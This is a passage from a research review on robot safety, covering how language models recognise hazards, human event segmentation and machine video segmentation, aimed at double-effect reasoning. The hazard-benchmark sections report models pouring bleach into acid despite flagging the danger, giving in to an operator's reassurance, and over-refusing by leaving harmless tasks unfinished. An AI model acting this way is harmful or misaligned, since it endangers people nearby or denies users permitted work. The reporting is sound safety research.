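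Recent work on robots suggests that general safety rules are useful only if the model applying them can already recognise the cases they cover. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) note that common-sense safety constraints, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or a wine glass upright, are "hard to exhaustively enumerate". They had a model write rules from images and hospital injury reports, and then revise the rules automatically. Revision raised one rulebook's agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best rulebook reached 84.3%. The rules were in plain English, and a model also had to decide whether an instruction broke them. For example, one rule required the robot to address potential hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity, and the model recognised that an unattended lit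 stove was such a hazard.

### How language models might supply relevance

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that a prompt mentioning bleach and acid makes text about chlorine gas more likely. The model doesn't search a database of facts and test each one for relevance, so it does roughly the same amount of computation for a given prompt whether or not it has also learned about mandolins. This removes much of what paralysed R1D1. The model also gives the robot a quick first guess at what matters in an unfamiliar scene, which logic programs never did.

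Such guesses can be accurate. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned hospital injury reports into short scenarios, such as a toddler with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and asked models which of four injuries was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy. But the options included the right injury, so the models didn't have to think of it themselves.

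*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is a harder test and includes much newer models. Alt gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene made it dangerous to carry out. For example, a model might be told to put a knife down when the only free surface is a child's toy box, or to light a candle that stands just below a cotton curtain. The model's input always included enough information to identify the danger, among ordinary notes and records, but never in the instruction. The only safe response was to decline and tell someone.

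The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes when asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did not exceed 10% in any setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models had flagged the hazard before acting, which is the most useful result for a double-effect reasoner. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas and planned to mention this in its report, but it still poured the bleach. A separate program could have added the flagged hazard to the encoding and forbidden the action. Alt similarly suggests a monitor that checks each of the robot's commands against the records.

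That would not catch everything. In 32% of the unsafe episodes where the models controlled a robot, they never mentioned the hazard. Part of the gap between chat and robot control may come from how much of each model's output the classifier received. Each task also has one clearly right answer, so the tasks don't cover minor or uncertain hazards, for which weighing harms against benefits is hardest.

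### How language models might only move the problem

In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models had much more trouble noticing dangers than avoiding the ones they were told about. They tested models that are now old on 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 risks. With a general reminder to be careful, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. When the experimenters told it which safety conditions to meet, it met 91.2% of those that came up. When they asked it to name the risks beforehand, it found only 53.3%.

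Newer models also miss unstated preconditions. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents this as a modern case of the frame problem, but it is closer to the qualification problem, because the models missed a precondition that nobody had stated.

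A model that always recommends driving would get such questions right, so counting right answers can mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a tiny edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. A model that understands the constraint should change its answer. The table shows how often some of the ten models gave the answer that respects the constraint.

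| | When the constraint applied | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which questions were included. Even so, most of the models' errors came from applying constraints that weren't there. Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash in tests of seven open-weight models. They found that the need for the car shifted the answer towards driving but didn't decide it. The models weighed a strict requirement against a short walk.

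If a model leaves out a real harm, the program permits too much, and if it adds an imaginary one, the program may forbid a rescue. *SayDo* shows the second error in practice. The two GPT models never gave in when the operator pressed them, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the robot. They also declined 84% of the time when a safe way to do a dangerous task was available, so they would often fail the requirement to look for a gentler way. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way in 53% of these episodes. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) similarly describes robots that ask a model to list every possible hazard and then detour around objects that pose no threat to them.

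Telling a model to reason about preconditions helps less than it seems to. One structured prompt raised a model's success on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the same method scored 100% in a ten-line prompt but between 0% and 30% in a 60-line one of the kind companies use, which is still shorter than a care robot's prompt would be.

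Models may also know the relevant fact and ignore it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil but full of numbers to calculate with, such as one about using a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused to go along with 54.8% of them. Some of the others recognised the impossibility and made the plan anyway. Without the distracting task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. Wu and colleagues chose requests that had already fooled a model, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the results support the distinction in *SayDo* between noticing a problem and acting on it.

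Some models in *SayDo* also gave way to an operator's reassurance, as Briggs's robot did. When a model declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes, but gave way under pressure in 54 more. When models gave way, they did so after the first bland reassurance 74% of the time. Alt proposes that an operator who overrides a refusal should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, which is close to the second of Briggs's three questions.

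Models that map images and instructions directly to movements have a further difficulty. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of scenes that call for the same motion, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four models only on the safe scenes. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. Learning a motion well didn't teach them when its effects would be harmful. A separate model that checked for danger helped only to the extent that it recognised the hazards.

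Finally, a model can judge the relevance only of the information it receives. Some systems first use vision software to label the objects in a scene and then ask a language model which combinations are dangerous. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) points out that the language model's view of the context is then limited to those labels. If the labels in the living room are "man", "shelf" and "child", even the best language model has no basis for mentioning soup. In *IS-Bench*, drawing boxes around the objects raised the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified from 47.8% to 65.7%, while adding the models' own captions of the scene didn't help.

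## How people divide continuous activity into events

An encoding must include events such as Shove and Catch as well as objects such as the man and the shelf, but a camera's images have no gaps between one event and the next. People constantly divide what they see into events, mostly without noticing. Psychologists call this *event segmentation*. They define an event as a stretch of time that an observer perceives as having a beginning and an end. This definition does not specify how many actions a philosopher would count in an event.

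### The button-press experiment

The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method in 1973. Viewers watch a film of an ordinary activity and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. The experimenter may ask for the largest units that seem natural (coarse segmentation) or the smallest (fine segmentation), but doesn't tell viewers what a unit is. For one film of a pump, *IBES* reports an average of 6.1 coarse units and 18.1 fine ones.

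Viewers tend to press at similar moments. In *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception* (Su and Swallow, 2024), 135 students watched someone tidy an office and someone do laundry. Their presses clustered 1.4 to 2.9 times as much as randomly timed presses would have. *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007), a review of the field, reports that people who segment the same film again mark many of the same boundaries.

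To score one viewer against a group, researchers usually cut the film into one-second bins and correlate the viewer's presses with the share of the group that pressed in each bin. Someone who presses often can't reach the same correlations as someone who presses rarely, so they rescale the result:

```
agreement = (r − lowest possible r) / (highest possible r − lowest possible r)
```

Fine units also nest inside coarse ones. In *What's Happening?* (Zacks and Tversky, 1997), 32 students segmented four activities twice, once coarsely and once finely. Coarse boundaries fell on average 2.5 seconds from the nearest fine boundary, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. The nesting was stronger for familiar activities, such as making a bed, than for unfamiliar ones, such as assembling a saxophone. Later studies found that coarse boundaries tend to come just after the nearest fine boundary,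 as they should if a large unit ends when its last small part does.

### Event segmentation theory

The most influential explanation is event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues set out in their review. They illustrate it with a man scraping food off a pile of plates:

1. The viewer holds an *event model* in working memory, a representation of what is happening now. It draws on long-term knowledge of how washing up usually goes.
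2. The event model guides predictions about the next few moments, for example that he will pick up another plate.
3. The brain compares these predictions with what happens. While they are accurate, it shields the event model from new sensory input, so the model stays stable if someone briefly walks in front of the sink.
4. After the last plate, the old pattern stops and prediction error rises.
5. The rise in error resets the event model and opens it to new input.
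6. A new model forms, predictions improve, and the brain shields the model again. The viewer experiences the change as a boundary.

This happens on several timescales at once, which would explain why smaller events nest inside larger ones. A brief rise in error at the end of each plate resets only a fine-grained model, while a coarse-grained model resets after a larger and longer rise.

If the theory is right, people segment activity whether or not anyone asks them to. Brain scans support this. When people simply watched films, activity in a network of brain regions rose briefly at the moments they later marked as boundaries. Memory also depends on these boundaries. Cutting stretches between boundaries from a film did not worsen viewers' memory of it, but cutting the boundaries did.

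### Rival explanations

Other researchers accept that prediction matters but disagree about what triggers a boundary. The main candidates would treat the man at the sink slightly differently:

| Trigger | What happens at the boundary | At the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A prediction turns out badly wrong | He turns on the tap when the viewer expected another plate |
| Uncertainty | The viewer can't predict with confidence | The pile is empty and he could do several things next |
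| Bayesian surprise | New evidence sharply changes the viewer's expectations | His hand goes to the tap, so the viewer now expects rinsing |
| Inferred hidden cause | A different cause becomes the likeliest explanation of what the viewer sees | "Rinsing" explains his movements better than "scraping" |

Prediction error and uncertainty don't always rise together. If the person being watched drops a fork, the prediction error is large, but he will probably pick it up and carry on, so the viewer's expectations about the rest of the activity barely change. Uncertainty can also rise before anything unexpected happens, which would let the viewer start looking for clues early.

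Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*, compared prediction error with uncertainty. They trained computer models on 18 hours of recorded everyday activities to predict the scene a third of a second ahead, and tested them on more than three and a half hours of new recordings. Each model learned a set of event types and inferred which one was producing the current scene. One version reconsidered that choice only when its error was high, another only when its uncertainty was high, and a third at every step. They measured uncertainty by disabling random parts of the network 32 times and checking how much its predictions varied.

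They adjusted the models to produce about as many boundaries as people do, but gave them no information about where people put those boundaries. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the typical agreement between a viewer and the group, the uncertainty version scored 46%, the version that reconsidered at every step 44%, and the error version 32%. These results favour uncertainty over error as the trigger, but they aren't evidence against hidden causes, because all three versions infer them. The models also had considerable help, because their input included the positions of the actor's joints and the names and locations of objects, some of which people had annotated by hand.

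In a follow-up study, *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) found that boundaries from the error model and the uncertainty model each helped predict where 30 viewers had put theirs, even after controlling for the other. Uncertainty was the stronger predictor. In brain scans of 45 other people, error boundaries were associated with changes in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, and uncertainty boundaries with changes in parietal regions. Together the two models explained about 20% of the variance in the viewers' boundaries. No model could explain more than about 36%, because viewers' judgments are only moderately reliable. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about hidden causes might account for some of the rest, but they didn't test this.

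Other results suggest different triggers for event boundaries. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries better than either the improbability of what happened or the uncertainty beforehand. Güler, Serin and Günseli argue in *Prediction error is out of context* (2025) that the stability of the context does more than prediction error to structure memories into episodes. Researchers have not agreed on a single trigger, and there may not be one.

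### What moves a boundary

Movement is the easiest influence to measure. In one study that Zacks and colleagues review, experimenters used a dance notation to record which of an actor's joints turned more than 45 degrees in each second. More joints changed position around boundaries than within events. In animations of two moving objects, movement predicted fine boundaries better than coarse ones. It also predicted boundaries better when the objects moved at random than when people steered them in a game.

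But people also segment written stories, which contain no visible movement. Readers are more likely to mark a boundary at a clause where the time, place, characters or objects, causes or goals change, and the more of these that change at once, the more likely they are to mark one. Nguyen (2024) explains in *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* that event segmentation theory implies a boundary where the chain of causes breaks, because the break makes the next moment hard to predict.

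The number of boundaries people mark also depends on their expertise and their instructions. Expert dancers marked fewer boundaries in a dance than novices did, and used cues that the novices didn't mention. People also mark fewer boundaries when asked for larger units. Students in Su and Swallow's study marked about 18 boundaries a minute when asked for changes of action, 4 when asked for changes of goal, and between 5 and 6 when asked for "events", which they could define as they liked.

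### Goals as well as motion

If people divide activity partly by what they think the actor is trying to do, the boundaries they draw between events contain information about intentions as well as movements. But people usually move differently when their goal changes, so the two are hard to separate.

Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Bias in Action*, used Michelle Kwan's short programme from the 1998 Olympics, which lasts just under three minutes. Ten skating trainers marked the exact beginning and end of each element, such as a jump or a spin. For the six elements that all ten named, their marks spanned an average of 1.9 seconds for an ending and 3.3 seconds for a beginning. Other viewers, some experts and some novices, then segmented the routine as it played. They marked an average of 4.9 of the six endings but only 3.0 of the six beginnings. Beginnings and endings accounted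 for 69% of the experts' marks and between 50% and 55% of the novices', compared with 28% expected by chance.

A jump ends when the blade hits the ice, so viewers could have found the endings from movement alone. To test this, Levine and colleagues showed the routine backwards to 24 more novices. The boundaries these viewers marked still lined up with the beginnings and ends of the elements, which the researchers took as evidence that viewers were following the skater's intentions even with the usual cues disrupted. Another study similarly found that people mark much the same boundaries whether a film runs forwards or backwards, but Su and Swallow cite that finding as a reason to doubt that goals are central. A reversed film keeps every stop and change of direction, so neither result separates goals from motion very well.

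Su and Swallow's own experiment is more convincing. Untrained viewers marked changes of action and goal, and these changes were associated with event boundaries even after allowing for how much the image changed and when the actor touched or released an object. These two measures don't capture every change in movement, since an arm can slow down or reverse without changing the image much.

Goals also help explain the nesting. In *Age Differences in the Perception of Goal Structure in Everyday Activity*, Kurby and Zacks divided films of everyday tasks into higher goals, such as pouring milk on cereal, and the smaller actions that achieve them, such as removing the cap. Viewers tended to mark both coarse and fine boundaries where this structure changed. When they described what they had just seen, they were more likely to mention higher goals for coarse units and lower ones for fine units.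 This resembles Anscombe's series of answers at the pump, in which each further "Why?" leads to a wider description.

Even infants seem to be sensitive to completed goals. At 10 to 11 months, they looked longer at a film that paused in the middle of an action than at one that paused after the actor had achieved a goal.

### Few studies of moral judgment

Hardly anyone has studied whether the way people segment an act affects how they judge it. Newtson found in 1973 that viewers who segmented finely were more likely to draw conclusions about the actor's permanent traits, and were more confident in those conclusions. Another researcher later tested this link in two studies, and only one supported it. In 1988, Lassiter found that viewers liked an actor more if they had segmented her behaviour finely. These are judgments of character, and none of the studies measured how viewers judged whether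 a harm was intended, who caused it or who was to blame.

Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong or permissible mainly by the agent's mental states, but also consider the causal link to the harm when assigning blame and punishment. This suggests that if a boundary between an act and an injury made the causal link seem weaker, it would reduce blame more than it would change judgments of permissibility, which are the judgments double effect concerns.

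It would also help to know whether disapproval changes where people place event boundaries, as it changes their judgments of intention in Knobe's experiments. *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception* reports that football fans' loyalties affected their later judgments of a match but not their perception of it. This is mildly encouraging evidence that disapproval may not move boundaries, though supporting a team is not the same as condemning an act.

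### One event or two in the shelf case

Nobody appears to have run a segmentation experiment on anything like the shelf case, so this is a hypothesis. Suppose viewers know the robot's plan and tend to place fine boundaries where it completes a goal. On the clearing reading, the shove achieves its purpose once the way is clear. The man is hurt when he lands, and the robot is already reaching for the shelf by then, so viewers may see the injury as something that happened after the shove. On the blocking reading, the shove achieves its purpose only when the shelf hits the man and stops. Viewers may then see the shove and the blow as a single event, and be more inclined to call the injury part of what the robot did than a result of it.

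There are reasons to doubt this. The man's fall ends in a sudden stop on either reading, and viewers tend to mark fine boundaries at such changes in movement whatever the plan. Su and Swallow also cite a study in which extra information about an actor's goals didn't change where people segmented very simple displays. And viewers may see the shove and the injury as one event on both readings because the shove so obviously leads to the injury. According to *Seeing the unseen?*, viewers don't automatically begin a new event when one moment is missing from a sequence that implies a cause.

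An experimenter could test the hypothesis with the shelf case by telling viewers the robot's plan, showing everyone the same shove, and asking them to mark the event boundaries and then say whether the injury was part of the act. In *Intentionality Effects on Event Boundaries*, Mathis and Papafragou similarly told participants that a woman wanted an orange either to eat with her breakfast or to use as a garnish, and then showed them an image.

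Even if the hypothesis is true of people, a double-effect program shouldn't use it as its test for a means. On both readings, a viewer asked for the largest units might see a single event, "the robot saves the child", that includes the injury. Changing the viewer's instructions would then change whether the injury counted as part of the act, although the robot's plan and the causes were the same.

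Coarse units would also damage the encoding, because a program that treats the whole rescue as one action has no separate variable for the shelf striking the man. The blocking reading then can't be distinguished from the clearing one, just as the footbridge couldn't be distinguished from the switch in the two-equation trolley model. Fine units are more likely to preserve the variable, but they follow movement more closely and contain less information about the goal, so the robot would need both levels.

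The robot would also have to divide up a shove before it happens, whereas viewers in these experiments divide up what they are watching. If the robot imagines the most likely future by running its predictive model forward, that future matches its predictions exactly, so there is no prediction error to mark a boundary. It would have to use something else, such as its uncertainty or the points at which its plan completes a goal.

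## How machines find actions and events in video

Computer vision researchers divide video in two ways. In *temporal action segmentation*, a program labels every frame with an action from a fixed list, such as "pour milk" or "stir". In *generic event boundary detection*, it marks the moments when people would say that one event ends and another begins, without naming the events. An encoding needs both names, such as Shove, and the times when things happen, so both tasks are relevant to the robot's problem.

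### Labelling every frame

A standard test is Breakfast, a dataset of about 77 hours of people preparing breakfast, in which each frame has one of 48 action labels. Most systems begin with a network that turns each moment of video into a list of numbers, often 2,048 of them. A second network takes the whole sequence and outputs, for every frame, a probability for each action. In *Polyphony* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues train their final stage with a loss that looks roughly like this:

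```
loss =  average over frames of −log(probability of the correct label)
        + 0.05 × (jumps in log-probability between neighbouring frames)²
        + 0.2  × (error in the predicted boundaries)
```

The first term treats each frame separately, so it barely penalizes a model that switches to a wrong label for two frames. The result is *over-segmentation*, in which the model breaks one long action into several short ones. The other two terms discourage these brief switches and reward label changes at the right moments.

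Researchers use three scores because each misses something. Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot reaching, shoving and catching, and a model makes a single two-frame mistake:

```
True        reach 1–40   shove 41–60   catch 61–100
Predicted   reach 1–40   shove 41–60   catch 61–85   shove 86–87   catch 88–100
```

*Frame accuracy* is the share of frames with the right label, here 98%.

The *edit score* compares the two lists of actions, ignoring durations. *Boundary Voting Network for Ambiguity-Aware Timestamp-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) explains that it uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. Here, two deletions make the lists match, and the longer list has five items, so the score is 1 − 2/5, or 60%.

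*Segment F1* counts a predicted segment as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true segment enough. Overlap is the time the two segments share divided by the total time they cover, and F1@50 requires at least 50%. Three of the five predicted segments are correct, so precision is 0.6. The model found all three true segments, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.75.

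A double-effect program that accepted this prediction would judge two shoves instead of one. Missing the shove would be a worse mistake. A one-second shove takes up 0.3% of a six-minute video, so a model could miss it and still have 99.7% accuracy. Mitsuoka and Hotta (2026), in *Combining Boundary Supervision and Segment-Level Regularization for Fine-Grained Action Segmentation*, warn that accuracy favours long segments in this way. When they added two terms to the loss of an older model, MS-TCN, its F1@10 on Breakfast rose from 50.6 to 56.0, while its accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%.

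### Recent scores and the fixed list

The table shows results from Zheng and colleagues and from *Dual-Stream Alignment for Action Segmentation* (2025), by Gammulle, Fookes and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source | Accuracy | Edit | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50Salads (making salads) | Gammulle and colleagues | 91.3 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Breakfast | Zheng and colleagues | 82.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| EgoProceL (varied tasks, such as repairs) | Gammulle and colleagues | 79.0 | 78.3 | 62.1 |
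| HA-ViD (assembly), right hand | Zheng and colleagues | 60.6 | 54.8 | 41.3 |
| HA-ViD, left hand | Zheng and colleagues | 57.1 | 53.7 | 39.6 |

Progress on Breakfast has been fast. MS-TCN, from 2019, had an F1@50 of 37.9.

The HA-ViD rows are the most relevant to the care robot, which may shove with one arm while reaching for the shelf with the other. A system that gives each frame one label can't represent both actions. HA-ViD labels each hand separately, and scores on it are much lower. Zheng and colleagues report that their model sometimes predicts coordinated hands when the hands are acting independently. They also report that it misses short, rare actions such as rotating a worm gear, and shoving a man out of the way of a falling shelf is also short and rare.

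The timing is less reliable than the labels suggest. In *Groupwise Selective State-Space Filtering for Accurate and Streaming Action Boundary Detection*, Çelik (2026) ignored the labels and checked only whether models put changes of action within a second of the right moment. On the Breakfast dataset, MS-TCN had an F1 of 0.349, and Çelik's detector had the best score, 0.457. In the shelf case, the shove and the outcome may be only a second apart.

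The fixed list is a more basic limitation. A model trained on Breakfast can only label a video of a man being shoved with one of its 48 kitchen actions. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can instead match frames to labels it was never trained to recognise in video. *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Action Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1@50 of only 5.4 with this approach on GTEA, a set of first-person kitchen videos. Gammulle and colleagues' trained model scored 85.2 on the same videos, though with a shorter list of actions.

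Asking a stronger model for the segments directly seems to work better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) describes a method in which such models segment a task and detect mistakes in it at the same time, without training for either. For *LA4VLA* (2026), researchers gave Qwen-3-VL-Plus two frames per second of robot demonstrations, and it returned a list of actions, each with a label, an instruction, a start and an end. This is close to the format a double-effect program could use. But the model also received a description of the task, and people checked and corrected its output. At two frames per second, a half-second shove might appear in only one frame.

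### Finding boundaries without a list

The main benchmark for boundary detection is Kinetics-GEBD, a set of clips about ten seconds long. Several annotators marked each clip wherever the subject, the object they were using, the action or the surroundings changed. On the strictest setting, a predicted boundary is correct if it is no further from a marked one than 5% of the clip's length, or half a second in a ten-second clip. The predictions for each clip are scored against the annotator whose boundaries they match best.

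One way to find boundaries needs no labels. Frames from the same event tend to look alike, and frames from different events less so. A program turns each frame into a list of numbers and computes how similar every pair of frames is. Here are invented similarities for four frames with a boundary in the middle:

```
         f1    f2    f3    f4
f1      1.0   0.9   0.2   0.1
f2      0.9   1.0   0.3   0.2
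f3      0.2   0.3   1.0   0.9
f4      0.1   0.2   0.9   1.0
```

The two frames before the boundary have a similarity of 0.9, as do the two after it, but pairs that cross the boundary average 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.9 gives a score of 0.7 for the middle of the sequence. If all four frames looked alike, the score would be near zero. The program repeats this comparison along the video and marks a candidate boundary wherever the score peaks.

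In *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared such a detector with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025. They also gave Gemini the detector's candidate boundaries and asked it to move, delete or add to them.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.850 | 0.554 | 0.671 |
| Similarity detector alone | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.717 |
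| Both | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.745 |

When Gemini worked alone, its boundaries were usually right, but it missed almost half of those that people had marked. The combination beat earlier methods that use no boundary labels, the best of which scored 0.713, though the best method trained on labels scored 0.796. Nearly all the improvement came from recall, and precision hardly changed. Gemini therefore helped mainly by adding missed boundaries or by moving candidates close enough to count as correct, though Kang and colleagues describe its contribution as semantic refinement.

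### Ten human judges and hour-long video

Kang and colleagues then tested whether Gemini could judge individual boundaries as well as people. They took 100 candidate boundaries from first-person videos of daily life. Gemini had accepted half of these candidates, and ten people accepted or rejected each one. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well each judge agreed with the majority of the other people. The ten people scored between 0.248 and 0.534, with an average of 0.415. Gemini scored 0.394 and ranked sixth among the eleven judges.

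Gemini was about as close to the consensus as a typical person, but the consensus was weak. Gemini matched it more often when people were more united, but its answer still differed from theirs on about three of the 23 candidates where all ten people agreed. People watched a two-minute clip around each candidate, while Gemini received 40 seconds of video at one frame per second, which may explain some of the disagreement.

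They used the same procedure to label 266 hours of video, which became a benchmark called EgoBoundary. Existing detectors did badly on it. One they trained on the new labels had an F1 of 0.478, and the best detector that uses no labels had 0.312. These figures measure overlap between segments, as F1@50 does, so they aren't directly comparable with the Kinetics-GEBD scores. The labels came from the similarity detector and Gemini rather than from people, but on 13 hours of video that people labelled, the procedure had an F1 of 0.828, which suggests that the labels are reasonable.

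A better score on EgoBoundary might not help the care robot. EgoBoundary's 5,282 boundaries are about three minutes apart on average and are meant to mark large changes, such as moving from the kitchen to the living room. At that scale, the tipping shelf, the shove and the rescue would probably all fall inside one event, which is too coarse for the encoding.

### Deciding without the future

The similarity detector compares frames on both sides of a possible boundary, so it has to wait for the later ones. A robot can't. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Generic Event Boundary Detection*, built a detector called ESTimator that uses only past and present frames. They based it on event segmentation theory, which ties boundaries to rises in prediction error. It works as follows:

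1. A network predicts the features of the next frame from those of recent frames.
2. When the frame arrives, the program measures the error as half of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features, which gives a number from 0 to 1.
3. It compares this error with a store of recent errors, and marks a boundary if the error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above their average.

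Suppose the recent errors average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The threshold is then 0.13, so an error of 0.15 marks a boundary. If the scene has been more chaotic and the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.175 and the same error doesn't mark one.

ESTimator had an F1 of 0.620 on Kinetics-GEBD at the strictest setting, compared with 0.569 for the best of the other online systems that Jung and colleagues adapted. It processes about 96 frames per second, fast enough for live video. The best trained offline method scored 0.796, presumably partly because it can see later frames. Çelik's detector similarly fell from 0.611 on 50Salads to 0.482 in a streaming version, though that version also had a simpler network.

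ESTimator is weaker evidence for event segmentation theory than its design suggests, because its training includes boundaries that people marked. The loss rewards large errors at those boundaries and small errors elsewhere, so the network learns to predict badly where people see a boundary. *Event-VStream* (Guo, Man and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor trained only to predict the next frame, but combines the predictor's error with the amount of movement and how far the current frame has drifted from the average of the event so far. The system writes a description only when the combined score marks a boundary.

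In their analysis, bursts of movement came about two seconds before the content of the scene changed. Their system also merges boundaries that are too close together, to avoid producing too much text. If the shelf hit the man a second after the shove, the system might write a single description covering both events.

An online detector could alert the robot that the shelf has begun to tip. But it can detect the robot's shove only after the shove has started, which is too late for the double-effect check.

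### Who did what to whom

Action labels usually leave out who is acting on whom. A *scene graph* represents this as a set of triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (man, beside, shelf). A video scene graph has such a set for every frame, or gives each triplet a start and end time.

Most earlier systems could use only the words in their training data. The widely used Action Genome dataset, for example, covers 35 kinds of object and 26 relations. Helsby, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OvDSGG*, set each word's initial weights in the classifier from a language model's representation of that word. Words without training examples keep these weights, so the system can still recognise them. It found between 10.0 and 20.4 percentage points more of the annotated triplets with unseen categories than the next-best system did. Someone still has to supply the vocabulary, so the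 system can recognise "shoving" without a training video of it only if the word is on the list.

*Synthetic Visual Genome 2* (2026), by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, presents a pipeline that tracks every object in a video, describes each one, and uses GPT-5 to identify how the objects are related. They used it to label 636,000 videos with over 35,000 different relation phrases. When people checked a sample, 93.8% of the objects and 85.4% of the relations were correct. Most of the wrong relations came from crowded scenes or hidden objects. A model they trained on this data named objects 13% better than GPT-5 and detected relations 15–20% better than the strongest open-source systems.

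These are good results for describing video, but an encoding may depend on several relations at once. If it needed four and errors were independent, all four would be right only 53% of the time. Errors are also likely in the shelf case, because the man may hide the child from the camera.

A machine may describe a relation correctly but leave out what double-effect reasoning needs. Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReLIC-SGG* that several phrases can describe one interaction, such as "on", "resting on" and "supported by", and that annotators leave out many valid relations. The choice of phrase hardly matters for most uses, but it does for double effect. "The shelf is on the man" leaves open whether he is holding it up, while "the shelf is supported by the man" implies that it would fall further without him.

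### A transcript of the shelf case

Suppose the care robot has an excellent system of this kind, and that every line of its output is correct. Just before the robot must decide, the transcript might look like this:

```
0.0–1.0 s   man     standing beside     shelf
0.0–1.0 s   child   sitting near        shelf
0.6 s       (event boundary)
0.6–1.0 s   shelf   tipping towards     child
0.6–1.0 s   robot   moving towards      man
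```

Both readings of the case fit these lines. On the clearing reading, the man is in the robot's way, but "standing beside" doesn't capture this because being in the way depends on the route the robot intends to take. The effects relevant to the doctrine are also missing, because at 1.0 seconds the shelf hasn't struck anyone and nobody is injured.

If the robot shoves the man, the transcript continues in one of two ways:

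```
Clearing                              Blocking
1.0–1.4 s  robot  pushing     man     1.0–1.4 s  robot  pushing     man
1.4–1.9 s  man    falling to  floor   1.4–1.9 s  man    falling to  floor
from 1.9 s robot  holding     shelf   from 1.9 s shelf  lying on    man
from 1.9 s child  sitting on  floor   from 1.9 s child  sitting on  floor
```

The difference is now visible, but too late for the robot to use. The transcript is also incomplete as a record for a later inquiry, because it omits what would have happened if the robot had stood still and the gentler things it could have done, such as pulling the man aside by the arm. The child is unhurt in both columns, but the shelf might have missed the child anyway, in which case the shove achieved nothing that could justify the injury.

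The blocking column also doesn't establish that the man's body saved the child. A bracket on the wall might have stopped the shelf, which then slid down onto him. The lines would be the same, but the shelf hitting him would not have been the means of saving the child. Gao and colleagues sort relations into seven types, including contact, motion, social interaction and extended goal-directed events, but none covers one event causing another or serving as a means to it.

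Adding "because" to the vocabulary would let the system write that the child is safe because the shelf hit the man. To check that claim, someone would need to know where the shelf would have landed if it had missed him, which the video does not show. The goal-directed type has a different problem, because a label such as "robot rescuing child" or "robot attacking man" already contains a judgment about the robot's intention.

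## Learning causal variables from perception

In most of these video systems, people chose the labels or relation words in advance. *Causal representation learning* tries to learn causal variables and the links between them from raw data such as images, without such a list. If it worked in the living room, the care robot could get variables like Struck and ChildHit from its cameras instead of from a programmer.

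### Why one set of images is not enough

The field assumes that hidden causal variables, V₁ to Vₙ, take their values according to a causal model, and that an unknown *mixing function* f turns those values into an image, X = f(V). In the shelf case, the variables might include the shelf's tilt and the man's position, and f would cover all the effects of the light and the camera. Given only the images, the learner has to find a function that undoes f and a graph of which variables affect which.

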